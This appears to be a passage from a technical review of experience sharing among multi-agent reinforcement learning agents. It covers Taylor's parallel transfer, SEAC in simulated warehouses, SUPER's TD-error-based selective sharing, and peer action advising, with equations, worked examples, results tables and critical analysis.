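| Both | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1,404 | 1,247 |

Taylor and colleagues concluded that transfer achieved comparable performance in a third of the time. The ratios support this, since they were about as good after nine days with sharing as after 29 days without it, or better. The load changes don't support it, because agents that shared nothing had a smoother load after nine days than any sharing group had at any point.

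The baseline also varied between two comparisons by nearly as much as the apparent benefit of sharing after 29 days. With the same nine cars and 29 days of training, agents without transfer had a ratio of 1.80 in one comparison and 1.69 in the other, while agents that shared both kinds of value had 1.68 in both. The benefit after nine days, 1.65 with sharing against 1.95 without, is larger and more convincing. As with Tan's hunters, the evidence that sharing speeds up learning is stronger than the evidence that it improves the final policy.

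Sharing priorities can also do harm. If three cars have learned to take turns charging and one copies another's priorities, both will try to charge at once and overload the supply. Taylor and colleagues therefore advised transferring only a small subset of priorities, and only while the agents are still exploring.

### Early or reliable

The argument for transferring knowledge early is that it helps most when the receiver has little of its own. But the source's knowledge is also least reliable then. How serious this is depends on what makes it unreliable.

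Random noise alone is no reason to delay sharing early estimates. If two agents each try the same action $n$ times and rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, each agent's average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and combining the two averages halves it. Combining lowers the variance from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $0.125\sigma^2$ after four tries each, and from $0.01\sigma^2$ to $0.005\sigma^2$ after 100 tries each. The reduction is 25 times larger in the early case, even though the shared estimate is much noisier. This assumes that the action is worth the same to both agents and that the receiver gives each estimate the right weight.

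Other early errors don't average out. After one episode each, two beginners in the corridor would both still value the first move at 0, so averaging would change nothing.

Even an accurate value can mislead if the source hasn't tried the alternatives. Taylor and colleagues blamed this for the poor start in 2013. If a bad action brings a small reward, the source may send that action's value to a neighbour whose other entries are empty. The neighbour then favours the bad action because it is the only one with a positive value. Its TD error won't correct this, because the value may well be right. The neighbour has to explore until it finds a better action.

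Tan's peer episodes avoid some of these problems because they record what happened rather than an inexperienced agent's estimates. But Tan's hunters benefited from averaging tables that were far from finished, so sharing early value estimates isn't always harmful.

The car experiments don't settle when agents should share. The three selection rules differ in which states they send as well as when, so the 2013 results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of state selection. Taylor and colleagues suggested sharing rarely at first, then more often, and then less again as there is less left to learn, but they didn't compare such schedules. The early harm in 2013 and the early benefit in 2014 don't necessarily conflict, because the first study counted overloads while the agents were learning, and the second tested their learned behavior after exploration ended.

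Waiting also can't fix a poor match between agents. In *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*, Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) objected that parallel transfer implicitly assumes states have similar values for all agents. In their system, agents pass tasks around a network, and a busy agent may need to act differently from an idle one. Supervisor programs regularly collect recent transitions, summarise each agent's local conditions and pass transitions only between agents whose conditions are similar. Garant and colleagues reported significant gains with hundreds of agents. Because the supervisors keep regrouping the agents, the method can adapt as neighbours change their behaviour.

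Taylor and colleagues returned to the question of how to select what to transfer in 2019, in *Parallel Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Systems: What, When and How to Transfer?* According to Castagna, agents using this method send Q-values while they are still learning, and use visit counts and performance measures to guide the transfer. In 2014, Taylor and colleagues had been wary of comparing visit counts, because agents with different learning rates can learn different amounts from the same number of visits. Counting also becomes impractical when states are very numerous or continuous. The 2019 method still used tables, whereas later methods for neural networks select experience by TD error or by an estimate of the agent's uncertainty.

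## Shared Experience Actor-Critic and the warehouse robots

If agents all face the same kind of task, each can train on everything that any of them does, without selecting what to share. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) tried this with neural networks in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They designed their algorithm, SEAC, for tasks with sparse rewards. An agent in such a task may act for a long time before it gets any reward, so one agent's first success can be very useful to the others.

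### The algorithm

In an actor-critic method, each agent trains two networks. The actor is its policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from what the agent currently observes. Independent learners train both networks on their own records only. In SEAC, each agent still has its own actor and critic, but training goes like this:

1. Every agent observes its surroundings and picks an action with its own policy.
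2. The environment gives each agent a reward and a new observation.
3. Every few steps, each agent updates its actor and critic on the latest records from all the agents.

In the experiments, the agents updated after five steps in each of four parallel copies of the environment, so each agent produced 20 records per update. With four agents, a SEAC learner trained on 80 records at a time, compared with 20 for an independent learner.

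Suppose agent $i$ is learning from a record made by agent $k$, with observation $o^k$, action $a^k$, reward $r^k$ and next observation $o'^k$. Agent $i$ first computes a TD error with its own critic, $V_i$:

$$\delta_i^k = r^k + \gamma V_i(o'^k) - V_i(o^k)$$

If the result is positive, the action turned out better than agent $i$'s critic predicted. Agent $i$ also computes an importance weight, because agent $k$ chose the action with a different policy:

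$$\rho_i^k = \frac{\pi_i(a^k|o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k|o^k)}$$

The actor then minimises the policy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi_i(a^i|o^i)\,\delta_i^i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \rho_i^k \,\log \pi_i(a^k|o^k)\,\delta_i^k$$

and the critic minimises the value loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = (\delta_i^i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \rho_i^k\,(\delta_i^k)^2$$

In each formula, the first term is ordinary independent learning, and the sum adds the other agents' records. Minimising the policy loss makes an action more likely if its TD error is positive and less likely if the error is negative. Minimising the value loss shrinks the TD errors.

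Suppose a peer delivers a shelf and gets a reward of 1. The learner's critic values the situation before the delivery at 0.2 and the situation after it at 0.1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the TD error is $1 + 0.099 - 0.2 \approx 0.9$. If the learner would pick the peer's action with probability 0.3 and the peer picked it with probability 0.25, the weight is $0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2$. The learner then becomes more likely to choose that action in the same situation, even if it has never made a delivery itself.

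The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the other agents' records count. At $\lambda = 0$, SEAC is the same as independent learning. Christianos and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, which counts other agents' records as much as the learner's own, apart from the importance weight. They also tried values down to 0.3 on one foraging task and one warehouse task, and performance was similar across most of that range. With three agents and importance weights that average 1, a learner's own records make up a third of the total weight at $\lambda = 1$ and about 63% at $\lambda = 0.3$.

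Methods with a centralised critic, such as MADDPG, also train on every agent's data, but each actor learns only from actions its own agent tried.

### What the agents must have in common

Christianos and colleagues assume that all the agents have the same observation and action spaces, and that an update computed from one agent's experience is useful to the others. The agents' reward functions can differ, but the environment should be symmetrical, so that two agents that swapped places would also swap rewards and prospects. Schäfer (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that SEAC agents can't determine from their experience whether this holds, so the designer has to check.

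The original proof also assumed that an agent's reward depends only on its own action, which is hard to reconcile with tasks where two agents must act together. Schäfer's 2024 version removes this assumption. It starts from the case where both agents follow the receiver's policy, which is approximately true only while the two policies are similar. The importance weight corrects for the choice of action but, as in the two worked examples, not for different states or partners.

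### Ten tasks with rare rewards

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC in 2020 on ten tasks in four environments, with five random seeds per task. Four of the tasks used a simulated warehouse. Each robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf, and it sees only the three-by-three square of cells around it. It earns a reward of 1 for bringing a requested shelf to a goal and nothing for intermediate steps. After a delivery, it has to find an empty place for the shelf before it can fetch another.

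In the other environments, agents of different skill levels collected food on a grid, three predators hunted a prey that at least two of them had to reach together, and three marines fought three others in StarCraft.

The two main baselines were independent learning and full parameter sharing, both using the same actor-critic method. The table gives average returns after training. For the warehouse, the return is the total number of deliveries the robots make in 500 steps, and for foraging it is the fraction of the food collected.

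| Task | Independent learning | One shared policy | SEAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse, 10×20 grid, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Warehouse, 10×11 grid, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, two agents that must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| StarCraft, three marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 |

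Sharing experience helped most where rewards were hardest to find. On the larger warehouse grid, SEAC's lead over independent learning is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the smaller grid the lead is less than twice its standard error, and five seeds are too few to establish a difference of that size. In the easiest foraging task, with two agents and one piece of food, SEAC did no better than either baseline.

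The StarCraft result is less impressive than its rank suggests. A win scored 1 and a defeat −1, and the SEAC marines scored close to zero by learning to run away.

Sharing experience added little computing time. SEAC used 2.8% more processor time than independent learning on average, and between 0.4% and 3.9% more on individual tasks. But the networks were small and the simulator was often the bottleneck. With larger networks, training every agent on every record would probably add more time.

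### Why learning started earlier

In the warehouse tasks, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly $1/N$ of the steps that independent learners needed, where $N$ is the number of agents. Pooling alone would be enough to produce this speedup. The $N$ robots together produce $N$ records at every step, and a SEAC learner trains on all of them, while an independent learner trains only on its own. The SEAC learner therefore gets the same amount of data in $1/N$ of the time. Its data also includes a successful delivery sooner, because any of the robots can make the first one.

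Christianos and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer training steps, which is also about what pooling the agents' experience would save. Pooling among $N$ agents would save $1 - 1/N$ of the steps, or between 50% and 75% for the two to four agents in these tasks.

The early start helps if steps in the environment are hard to collect. But it doesn't show that a peer's record is better than one of the learner's own, or that learning together has any advantage beyond the extra data.

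Christianos and colleagues also compared Q-learning with and without sharing, using the same amount of data per update. Independent learners drew each training batch from their own replay buffers, while sharing learners drew from all agents' buffers. Sharing raised returns significantly on a foraging task. On a warehouse task, it made results more consistent across seeds but hardly changed the average return.

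Schäfer suggests that SEAC gained more from sharing than the Q-learning agents did partly because it used more transitions per update. However, the Q-learning agents also trained on older transitions, recorded when their partners behaved differently, so the amount of data is not the only difference between the two experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that sharing every transition can destabilise this version of Q-learning, and SEAC also did poorly in their comparison.

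### When one agent learns ahead of the rest

Extra data doesn't fully explain SEAC's higher final returns. Christianos and colleagues report that the independent learners levelled off below SEAC on the harder warehouse tasks, so more training steps would probably not have let them catch up. The agents that shared one policy also trained on everyone's experience, and they did worse than the independent learners.

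Christianos and colleagues conjecture that SEAC's final returns were higher because agents that share experience improve at similar rates and, since each has its own network, can still develop different policies and coordinate better.

The first part matters because an agent that learns early can hold the others back. In the hard version of the two-robot warehouse task, only one shelf is requested at a time, so if one robot learns to deliver shelves, the other seldom earns a reward and has little to learn from. In foraging, an agent that is ahead increasingly seeks food it can collect alone, while the others are still wandering. In StarCraft, a marine that fights without help loses, and may wrongly learn that fighting is never worthwhile.

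The predators have a similar problem, because one that has learned to approach the prey gets no reward until another learns to do the same. In all these cases, an agent's progress changes what its peers can learn. Sharing experience could help by giving slower agents records of behaviour they have had no chance to practise.

As evidence, Christianos and colleagues compared the best and worst of the four robots on the 10×20 grid. The independent robots started improving later and at different rates, and the one that improved most slowly also had the lowest return at the end. This fits the conjecture, but a robot's return counts its deliveries, so a capable robot can have a low return because another reaches the requested shelves first. An experimenter could test the explanation directly by giving one robot a head start and measuring the effect on the others, with and without sharing.

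One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work in 2020, called this part of the analysis "circumstantial" and asked for more detailed experiments.

Similar rates of improvement can't be enough by themselves. Agents that all follow one policy improve at the same rate by design, yet they made fewer deliveries on the 10×20 grid than independent learners. If the conjecture is right, the differences between SEAC's agents must matter a lot, even though they seem to have been small. Most of the importance weights that Christianos and colleagues tracked for one agent in the hard two-robot task stayed between 0.5 and 1.5.

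If the weights average 1 and all fall in that range, their mean square is at most 1.25. By the rule of thumb used for Example 1, each borrowed record is then worth at least 80% as much as one of the learner's own. This explains why SEAC could work without the caps that many other methods put on their weights.

It also means that Christianos and colleagues tested the method on agents with similar policies. If a peer picks an action with probability 0.9 and the learner would pick it with probability 0.05, the weight is about 0.06 and the record barely counts. If the probabilities are reversed, the weight is 18 and a single record can dominate the batch. Another NeurIPS reviewer had expected the weights to shrink towards zero and was surprised that SEAC worked. The reviewer accepted the explanation in the researchers' reply but wanted them to say more clearly that the method leads only to similar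 policies.

All the agents train on the same records, so little keeps their policies different. Christianos and colleagues attribute the differences that remain to the networks' random starting weights and to a term in the policy loss that rewards each agent for varying its own actions.

### One shared network as a rival

A benchmark from the same research group suggests that sharing a single policy works better in the warehouse than the 2020 tests indicated. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) covers nine algorithms, and Schäfer's thesis gives their results with and without parameter sharing. The table shows the highest average returns in the warehouse for two of them, IA2C and MAPPO. IA2C is the independent actor-critic method that SEAC builds on, and MAPPO is a version of PPO whose critic learns from information about all the agents.

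| Warehouse task | IA2C, separate networks | IA2C, shared network | MAPPO, separate networks | MAPPO, shared network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10×11 grid, two robots | 5.56 | 8.18 | 17.48 | 21.16 |
| 10×11 grid, four robots | 18.02 | 26.34 | 38.74 | 49.42 |
| 10×20 grid, four robots | 3.10 | 6.54 | 13.78 | 27.00 |

Sharing a network raised the return in every case and about doubled it on the larger grid. In the SEAC experiments, sharing a network had lowered the return on that grid by almost a third.

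Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In the benchmark, all the robots were rewarded for any delivery, whereas each of SEAC's robots received its own reward. The benchmark's settings were also tuned separately for shared and separate networks. Christianos and colleagues tuned theirs only for independent learners in the warehouse, and used the same settings for SEAC and the shared policy.

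The benchmark runs on the 10×20 grid were shorter as well. This could matter because parameter sharing, as Schäfer describes it, speeds up learning by training one network on every agent's data, but limits how far the agents can specialise. Shorter runs may therefore favour parameter sharing, because they benefit from the faster learning and may end before the limit on specialisation affects the results.

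Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with three established methods, MADDPG, QMIX and ROMA, all of which made practically no deliveries in the warehouse. A third NeurIPS reviewer recommended rejecting the paper because the baselines seemed weak. MADDPG and QMIX also failed in the benchmark's warehouse, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain their scores of zero in the SEAC experiments. But MAPPO with a shared network reached 27.00 on the 10×20 grid, slightly above SEAC's 23.96. These two scores can't be compared directly because the rewards and training times differed, but SEAC's lead over MADDPG, QMIX and ROMA doesn't show that it beats the best alternatives.

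A shared network can still learn different behaviour for different agents if its input describes the agent it is controlling. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an economic simulation in which one network controls every agent but receives each agent's own characteristics, such as its productivity, as part of the observation. This is the same solution as adding labels so that a value estimator can tell states or task variants apart.

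Parameter sharing remains common in warehouse experiments. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), which studies how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, uses parameter sharing in teams of four warehouse robots for both training methods it compares.

### Limits and later versions

In *Collaborative Training of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2022), Christianos placed SEAC between separate learning and full parameter sharing, and acknowledged that it works poorly when agents need very different policies. It also needs as many networks as independent learning, and larger training batches. An alternative that Christianos helped develop sorts agents into groups and gives each group one network. It requires much less computation, and the researchers tested it with up to 200 agents.

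SEAC's weights reduce the influence of actions that the learner is unlikely to take, but SEAC has no rule for excluding a peer altogether. *Off-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, published by Chen, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, adds one. An agent may use a peer's experience only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is below a set threshold. Chen and colleagues found that passing experience directly between agents with different roles can do harm, and that even the experience of identical agents needs adjusting before others use it. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones in StarCraft and simulated football.

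Researchers still use SEAC. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) trained agents with SEAC and with independent actor-critic on four sets of tasks, including warehouse and foraging tasks, for up to 400 million steps. It did this to test ways of explaining the resulting policies, not to measure the benefit of sharing.

*Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends shared experience to actions that combine a choice with a number, such as which way to kick a ball and how hard. Teams of three, five or ten agents learn from a shared replay buffer, and the system fuses their choices when it acts. The study compares these teams with single agents, which have no peers to learn from and no choices to fuse, so either difference could affect performance. Separating the two effects would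 require a team of the same size that fuses its choices but learns without sharing, much as Tan compared equal numbers of hunters in 1993.

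## Sending only the most surprising transitions

SEAC's learners train on every transition that any of them produces, including many routine ones. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024), each agent sends its peers only the transitions that surprised it most. The method, SUPER, is for agents that use Q-learning with neural networks, and it measures surprise by the size of the TD error. An agent that finds a reward where it expected none has a large TD error, and its peers may not have found that reward yet.

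The measure comes from a technique for single agents. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed drawing surprising transitions from the replay buffer more often than others. Ideally, a learner would pick the transitions from which it could learn most. It can't measure that directly, but Q-learning computes the TD error anyway. The method is still in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of drawing transition $i$ as

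$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the TD error, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being sampled. With $\alpha = 0$ all transitions are equally likely, and with $\alpha = 1$ the probability is proportional to $p_i$. Favouring some transitions distorts the averages a learner computes, so the learner multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as $P(i)$ grows. This correction is partial at first and becomes complete by the end of training.

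### Choosing what to send

SUPER adds one step, the second below, to ordinary Q-learning:

1. The agents act for a few steps, and each stores its transitions in its own buffer.
2. Each agent picks its most surprising new transitions and copies them into all the other agents' buffers.
3. Each agent draws a batch from its own buffer and trains on it.

The batch stays the same size, so an agent that shares experience does no more training than one that learns alone, whereas Tan's hunters and SEAC's learners do more when they share.

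Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three ways of picking which transitions to share. Under the quantile rule, an agent keeps a list of the absolute TD errors of its last $k$ transitions, 1,500 by default. To share a fraction $\beta$ of its experience, it sends a new transition if that transition's absolute TD error is at least as large as the $k\beta$-th largest on the list. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the default $k$, the new error must be at least the 150th largest value.

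Suppose the list holds only ten errors, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.6, and $\beta = 0.2$. The threshold is the second largest error, 1.2, so the agent sends a transition with an error of 1.5 but not one with an error of 1.1. If all the errors shrink tenfold as the agent learns, the threshold falls to 0.12 and the agent still sends about a fifth of its transitions.

The Gaussian rule replaces the list with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which take less memory. The agent sends a transition if

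$$|\delta| > \mu + c\,\sigma^2$$

where $c$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\beta$. In the example, $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma^2 = 0.54$ and $c = 0.84$, so the threshold is 1.05 and the agent also sends the transition with an error of 1.1. The published formula uses the variance, although a normal distribution calls for the standard deviation, which would give a threshold of 1.22. In the experiments, this rule often missed its target. It never sent much less than 1% of transitions, even when the target was 0.01%.

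The stochastic rule sends each transition with a probability that depends on its error:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; \beta k\,\frac{|\delta|^{\alpha}}{\sum_j |\delta_j|^{\alpha}}\right)$$

The ten errors add up to 6, so with $\alpha = 1$ a transition with an error of 1.5 has a probability of $0.2 \times 10 \times 1.5/6 = 0.5$. The published formula leaves out the factor $k$. Without it, however, an agent would send fewer than one transition per 1,500, and this rule generally met its targets in the experiments.

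### Results in three games

In Pursuit, eight agents hunt 30 randomly moving targets on a 16-by-16 grid. When at least two pursuers surround a target, each of them gets a reward of 5. Every step carries a small penalty, so a team that caught nothing would end an episode with a total reward of about −400. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other. In Adversarial-Pursuit, eight prey avoid four predators and lose a point each time a predator tags them. For the main tests of Battle and Adversarial-Pursuit, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the opposing team beforehand and then froze it.

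The table shows the team's total return after 800,000 steps of Pursuit and 300,000 steps of the other two games. The target was for the SUPER agents to share 10% of their transitions.

| Method | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial-Pursuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No sharing | 181 | 9.5 | −720 |
| SUPER, quantile rule | 455 | 17.1 | −506 |
| SUPER, Gaussian rule | 374 | 16.3 | −480 |
| SUPER, stochastic rule | 266 | 7.4 | −583 |
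| Sharing everything | 148 | 9.3 | −569 |
| One shared network | −139 | 15.2 | −269 |
| SEAC | 33 | −2.7 | −993 |

With the quantile rule, the return in Pursuit rose from 181.4 to 454.5. The standard deviations are only about 4 and 6, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase, even with few runs. (Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the number of runs as three in one place and five in another.) In Adversarial-Pursuit, the return rose from −719.8 to −506.3. In Battle, it rose from −19.0 to 5.5 after 150,000 steps, but by 300,000 steps the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds, so much of the benefit there was faster learning.

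The quantile and Gaussian rules also beat no sharing in three other multi-agent games and in two versions of Space Invaders. In one version, each agent played its own copy of the game, so the agents could affect each other only through what they shared.

Parameter sharing did clearly best in Adversarial-Pursuit, with a return of −269, but did worse than no sharing in Pursuit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute the Pursuit result to pursuers needing to behave differently from one another, since they have to approach a target from different sides. The prey in Adversarial-Pursuit all have much the same job, which may be why a single network worked well for them.

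SEAC needed about 8 million steps to catch up in Pursuit, roughly ten times as many as SUPER. But SEAC discards its records after one update, while Q-learning reuses them. The tests didn't include SEAC's own algorithm with sharing switched off, so we can't tell from its low scores whether sharing helped or harmed it.

### Less data, better chosen

With SUPER, agents send fewer transitions than when they share everything, and they choose which to send by TD error. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also had agents send a small random selection. In Pursuit and Battle, neither random sharing nor sharing everything significantly improved on no sharing, and both did significantly worse than SUPER.

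The comparison with random selection is the most informative in the study because agents receive a small fraction of their peers' transitions either way and make the same number of updates. It shows that the choice of transitions mattered, at least in these two games.

The results in Adversarial-Pursuit are less clear. Sharing every transition achieved about 70% of the quantile rule's improvement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the comparison depends heavily on how long the agents train.

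They also varied the shared fraction in Pursuit from 0.01% to 100%. Performance was best between 1% and 10%, and sharing everything did slightly worse than sharing nothing. When eight agents each share 10% of their transitions, each agent receives 0.7 transitions for every one it collects, so about 59% ($1/1.7$) of its data is its own. That figure is 93% when agents share 1% and 12.5% when they share everything.

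### Two agents balancing poles

An earlier experiment also found no benefit from sharing random transitions, but it found that selecting them by TD error was harmful. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) trained pairs of Q-learning agents on separate copies of Cart-Pole. After each episode, an agent could receive up to 128 transitions from its partner.

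In a method called focused sharing, the receiver divided the possible states into cells, counted its own recorded transitions for each cell and action, and requested more wherever it had ten or fewer. The partner then sent a random selection of matching transitions.

An agent completed the task when it balanced the pole almost perfectly in ten consecutive episodes. The table gives averages over 100 agents per method. An agent that hadn't succeeded after 1,000 episodes counted as a failure and received a score of 1,000.

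| Replay method | What the agents shared | Episodes needed | Failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform | Nothing | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Random transitions | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Transitions the receiver lacked | 154 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Nothing | 300 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Transitions favoured by the sender's TD error | 460 | 26 |
| Prioritised | Transitions the receiver lacked, favoured by the sender's TD error | 207 | 5 |

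Focused sharing cut the number of episodes each agent needed by 51%, to 154. Two agents together played about 309 episodes, nearly as many as one agent learning alone. The method therefore halves the number of episodes needed to train two agents, but saves almost none if only one agent is needed.

Adding partners beyond the first brought little further benefit. The median number of episodes fell from 254 for a single agent to 111 with two agents and 99 with four, then rose to 123 with ten. Souza and colleagues limited how much each partner could send but not how much an agent could receive in total, so an agent in a group of ten could receive 1,152 transitions after an episode in which it had collected at most 200 of its own.

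The harm seen with selection by TD error is harder to interpret, because the pairs that selected this way also used prioritised replay, while the pairs that shared random transitions used uniform replay. No pair combined random sharing with prioritised replay, so the selection method may not have caused the harm.

Souza and colleagues suspect that the new transitions, which enter the buffer with top priority, were drawn in place of older ones. But an agent draws 6,400 transitions during a full 200-step episode, so drawing each of the 128 new ones once accounts for only 2% of the draws. The effect could be larger in short early episodes.

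The published settings suggest another possible cause. Prioritised replay normally strengthens its correction for uneven sampling until the correction is complete, but here it fades to nothing. If that isn't a misprint, the agents had no protection against skewed batches later in training. Agents that learned alone would also be affected, but perhaps less, because they didn't receive an already skewed selection from other agents.

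### Why sharing everything sometimes works

Christianos and colleagues found that sharing everything helped in most of their tasks, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no benefit in Pursuit or Battle. The first group used an actor-critic method and the second used Q-learning, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Christianos and colleagues also let Q-learning agents draw from each other's buffers, and returns rose significantly on a foraging task. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mistakenly say that experiment showed no improvement.

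Dahal and Vaezi (2025) also found a benefit with Q-learning. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, they simulated two mobile-phone base stations that learned to avoid disrupting each other's signals. Stations that shared everything did much better than stations that shared nothing. Sharing about a quarter of the transitions gave 98% of the data rate achieved by sharing everything, so selection mainly reduced communication.

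Importance weights probably don't explain the conflict either. One-step Q-learning doesn't need them, and the weights in SEAC were mostly close to 1, so they had little effect. But SEAC's agents behaved alike, which makes transitions from other agents more useful.

Corrections may matter more when learners differ. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from sharing rollouts between dissimilar agents, using four mechanisms to account for differences in ability and policy.

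The tasks differed in ways that could matter more. SEAC's tasks had sparse rewards, which make a peer's first success especially valuable. Pursuit gives small rewards for touching a target, so the agents have something to learn from before their first catch. SEAC's experiments mostly involved two to four agents, and Dahal and Vaezi's involved two, while Pursuit had eight. When more agents share experience, each agent's own data makes up a smaller share of what it trains on.

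The training settings also put sharing everything at a disadvantage in Pursuit, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues tuned them for agents that didn't share. According to their description, each agent collects four transitions and then draws a batch of 32, so without sharing it uses each transition about eight times on average. If eight agents share everything, 32 new transitions arrive for every 32 that an agent draws, so it uses each only about once. With 10% sharing, it uses each nearly five times.

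A SEAC learner, by contrast, trains on every record it receives. Larger batches might have let the pursuers benefit from sharing everything too, but would have required more computation. The Pursuit result therefore shows that sharing everything was a poor use of a fixed number of updates, but not that the extra data itself was harmful.

### When the sender's surprise is a poor guide

SUPER selects transitions by the sender's TD error, but their usefulness depends on what the receiver has yet to learn. In the three-cell corridor, suppose agent A has learned the correct values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, while agent B has a blank table. A's TD error is zero on all three useful transitions, so A would not send them, even though B would have an error of 1 on the last one. A also considers each transition only once, when it is new, so a learner that joins late misses the early discoveries.

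The opposite mistake is to send transitions the receiver has already learned, as a slow learner often will. This does less harm in SUPER's experiments because the receivers use prioritised replay, which draws a transition less often once the receiver has trained on it and it has proved unsurprising. But prioritised replay can't recover useful transitions that the sender never sent.

Random rewards cause a different problem. Suppose an action pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Eight agents already value it correctly. A win then gives an absolute TD error of 9, and a loss gives an error of 1. If each agent tries the action 1,000 times and sends the most surprising tenth, it sends its 100 wins and none of its losses. Every agent ends up with 1,000 records of its own and 700 borrowed wins, and the average becomes

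$$\frac{800 \times 10}{1{,}700} \approx 4.7$$

The agents would now choose this action over a safe one worth 2. More experience doesn't correct the estimate. Even when the estimate is 4.7, a win is more surprising than a loss, with an error of 5.3 against 4.7, so the agents keep sending wins. The weights in prioritised replay don't help either, because they correct for how a learner draws from its buffer but not for how the sender chose what to put there.

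A milder version of this problem affects single agents. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) notes that favouring transitions with large TD errors shifts the distribution of next states a learner trains on. The targets in Pursuit move at random, so SUPER's selection may have introduced some bias there too, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the sender's TD error "merely a heuristic" and don't expect it to work if agents have entirely different roles. The heuristic makes most sense when agents have the same task and are at about the same stage of learning, because one agent's discovery is then probably new to the others. Souza's results with pairs of identical agents give some reason for caution even in that case, but the evidence is weak because the comparison was flawed.

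Agents can also select transitions by their relevance to the receiver. Souza's focused agents requested experience they lacked. Dahal and Vaezi's base stations shared a transition only if interference from the neighbouring cell exceeded a threshold, which made it relevant to the neighbour. Their reward formula also penalises a station whenever interference exceeds that threshold, so the stations mostly shared their failures. Dahal and Vaezi didn't test sharing a random quarter of the transitions, so it isn't clear how much this criterion contributed.

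Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest choosing transitions by each receiver's own TD error, but a receiver can't calculate that error until it sees the transition, so senders would have to share every transition instead of only a few. They also suggest that senders could learn to predict the receivers' errors. That would keep communication low, but the errors change whenever a receiver learns, so the predictions would quickly go out of date. Another option is to choose transitions based on the receiver's uncertainty about a state.

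## Choosing a temporary teacher among learners

A sender that picks transitions by its own TD error can miss what the receiver still has to learn. In other methods, a receiver that is uncertain looks for a learner that knows more. Many of these methods replace transition sharing with action advising, in which a student asks a teacher which action to take. A budget usually limits how often the student can ask, because communication uses resources and human teachers have limited attention.

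With a limited budget, it matters which states the advice is for. Torrey and Taylor, who introduced the budget in 2013, had the teacher advise only where the choice of action makes a large difference, measured by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_{\text{teacher}}(s,a) - \min_a Q_{\text{teacher}}(s,a)$$

If the teacher values two actions at 0.9 and 0.1, the importance is 0.8. If it values both at 0.5, either will do and advice would be wasted. This measure makes sense for a teacher that has finished training, but in a learner, a large difference may only mean that it has tried one action and not the other.

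### Learners that advise each other

In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), da Silva, Glatt and Costa let agents advise each other while all of them were learning. An unsure agent broadcasts its state. Any peer that is confident enough about that state replies with the action it would take, and the first agent follows the majority. Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it.

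Suppose an agent has visited a state $n$ times, and the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values there is $g$. The probabilities that it asks for advice and gives it are

$$P_{\text{ask}} = (1+v_a)^{-\sqrt{n}}, \qquad P_{\text{give}} = 1-(1+v_g)^{-g\sqrt{n}}$$

With the published settings, $v_a = 0.5$ and $v_g = 1.5$, an agent always asks in a new state, but only 44% of the time after four visits and 2% after 100. If the gap is 0.1, a peer replies 17% of the time after four visits and 60% after 100. A second version, for agents without Q-values, uses visit counts alone.

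The test was Half Field Offense, a simplified game of robot football, with three learners attacking a highly skilled goalkeeper. Over 50 runs of 5,000 episodes, agents using these formulas scored significantly more often than independent learners from about episode 1,400. They each had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice and used less than 40% of it.

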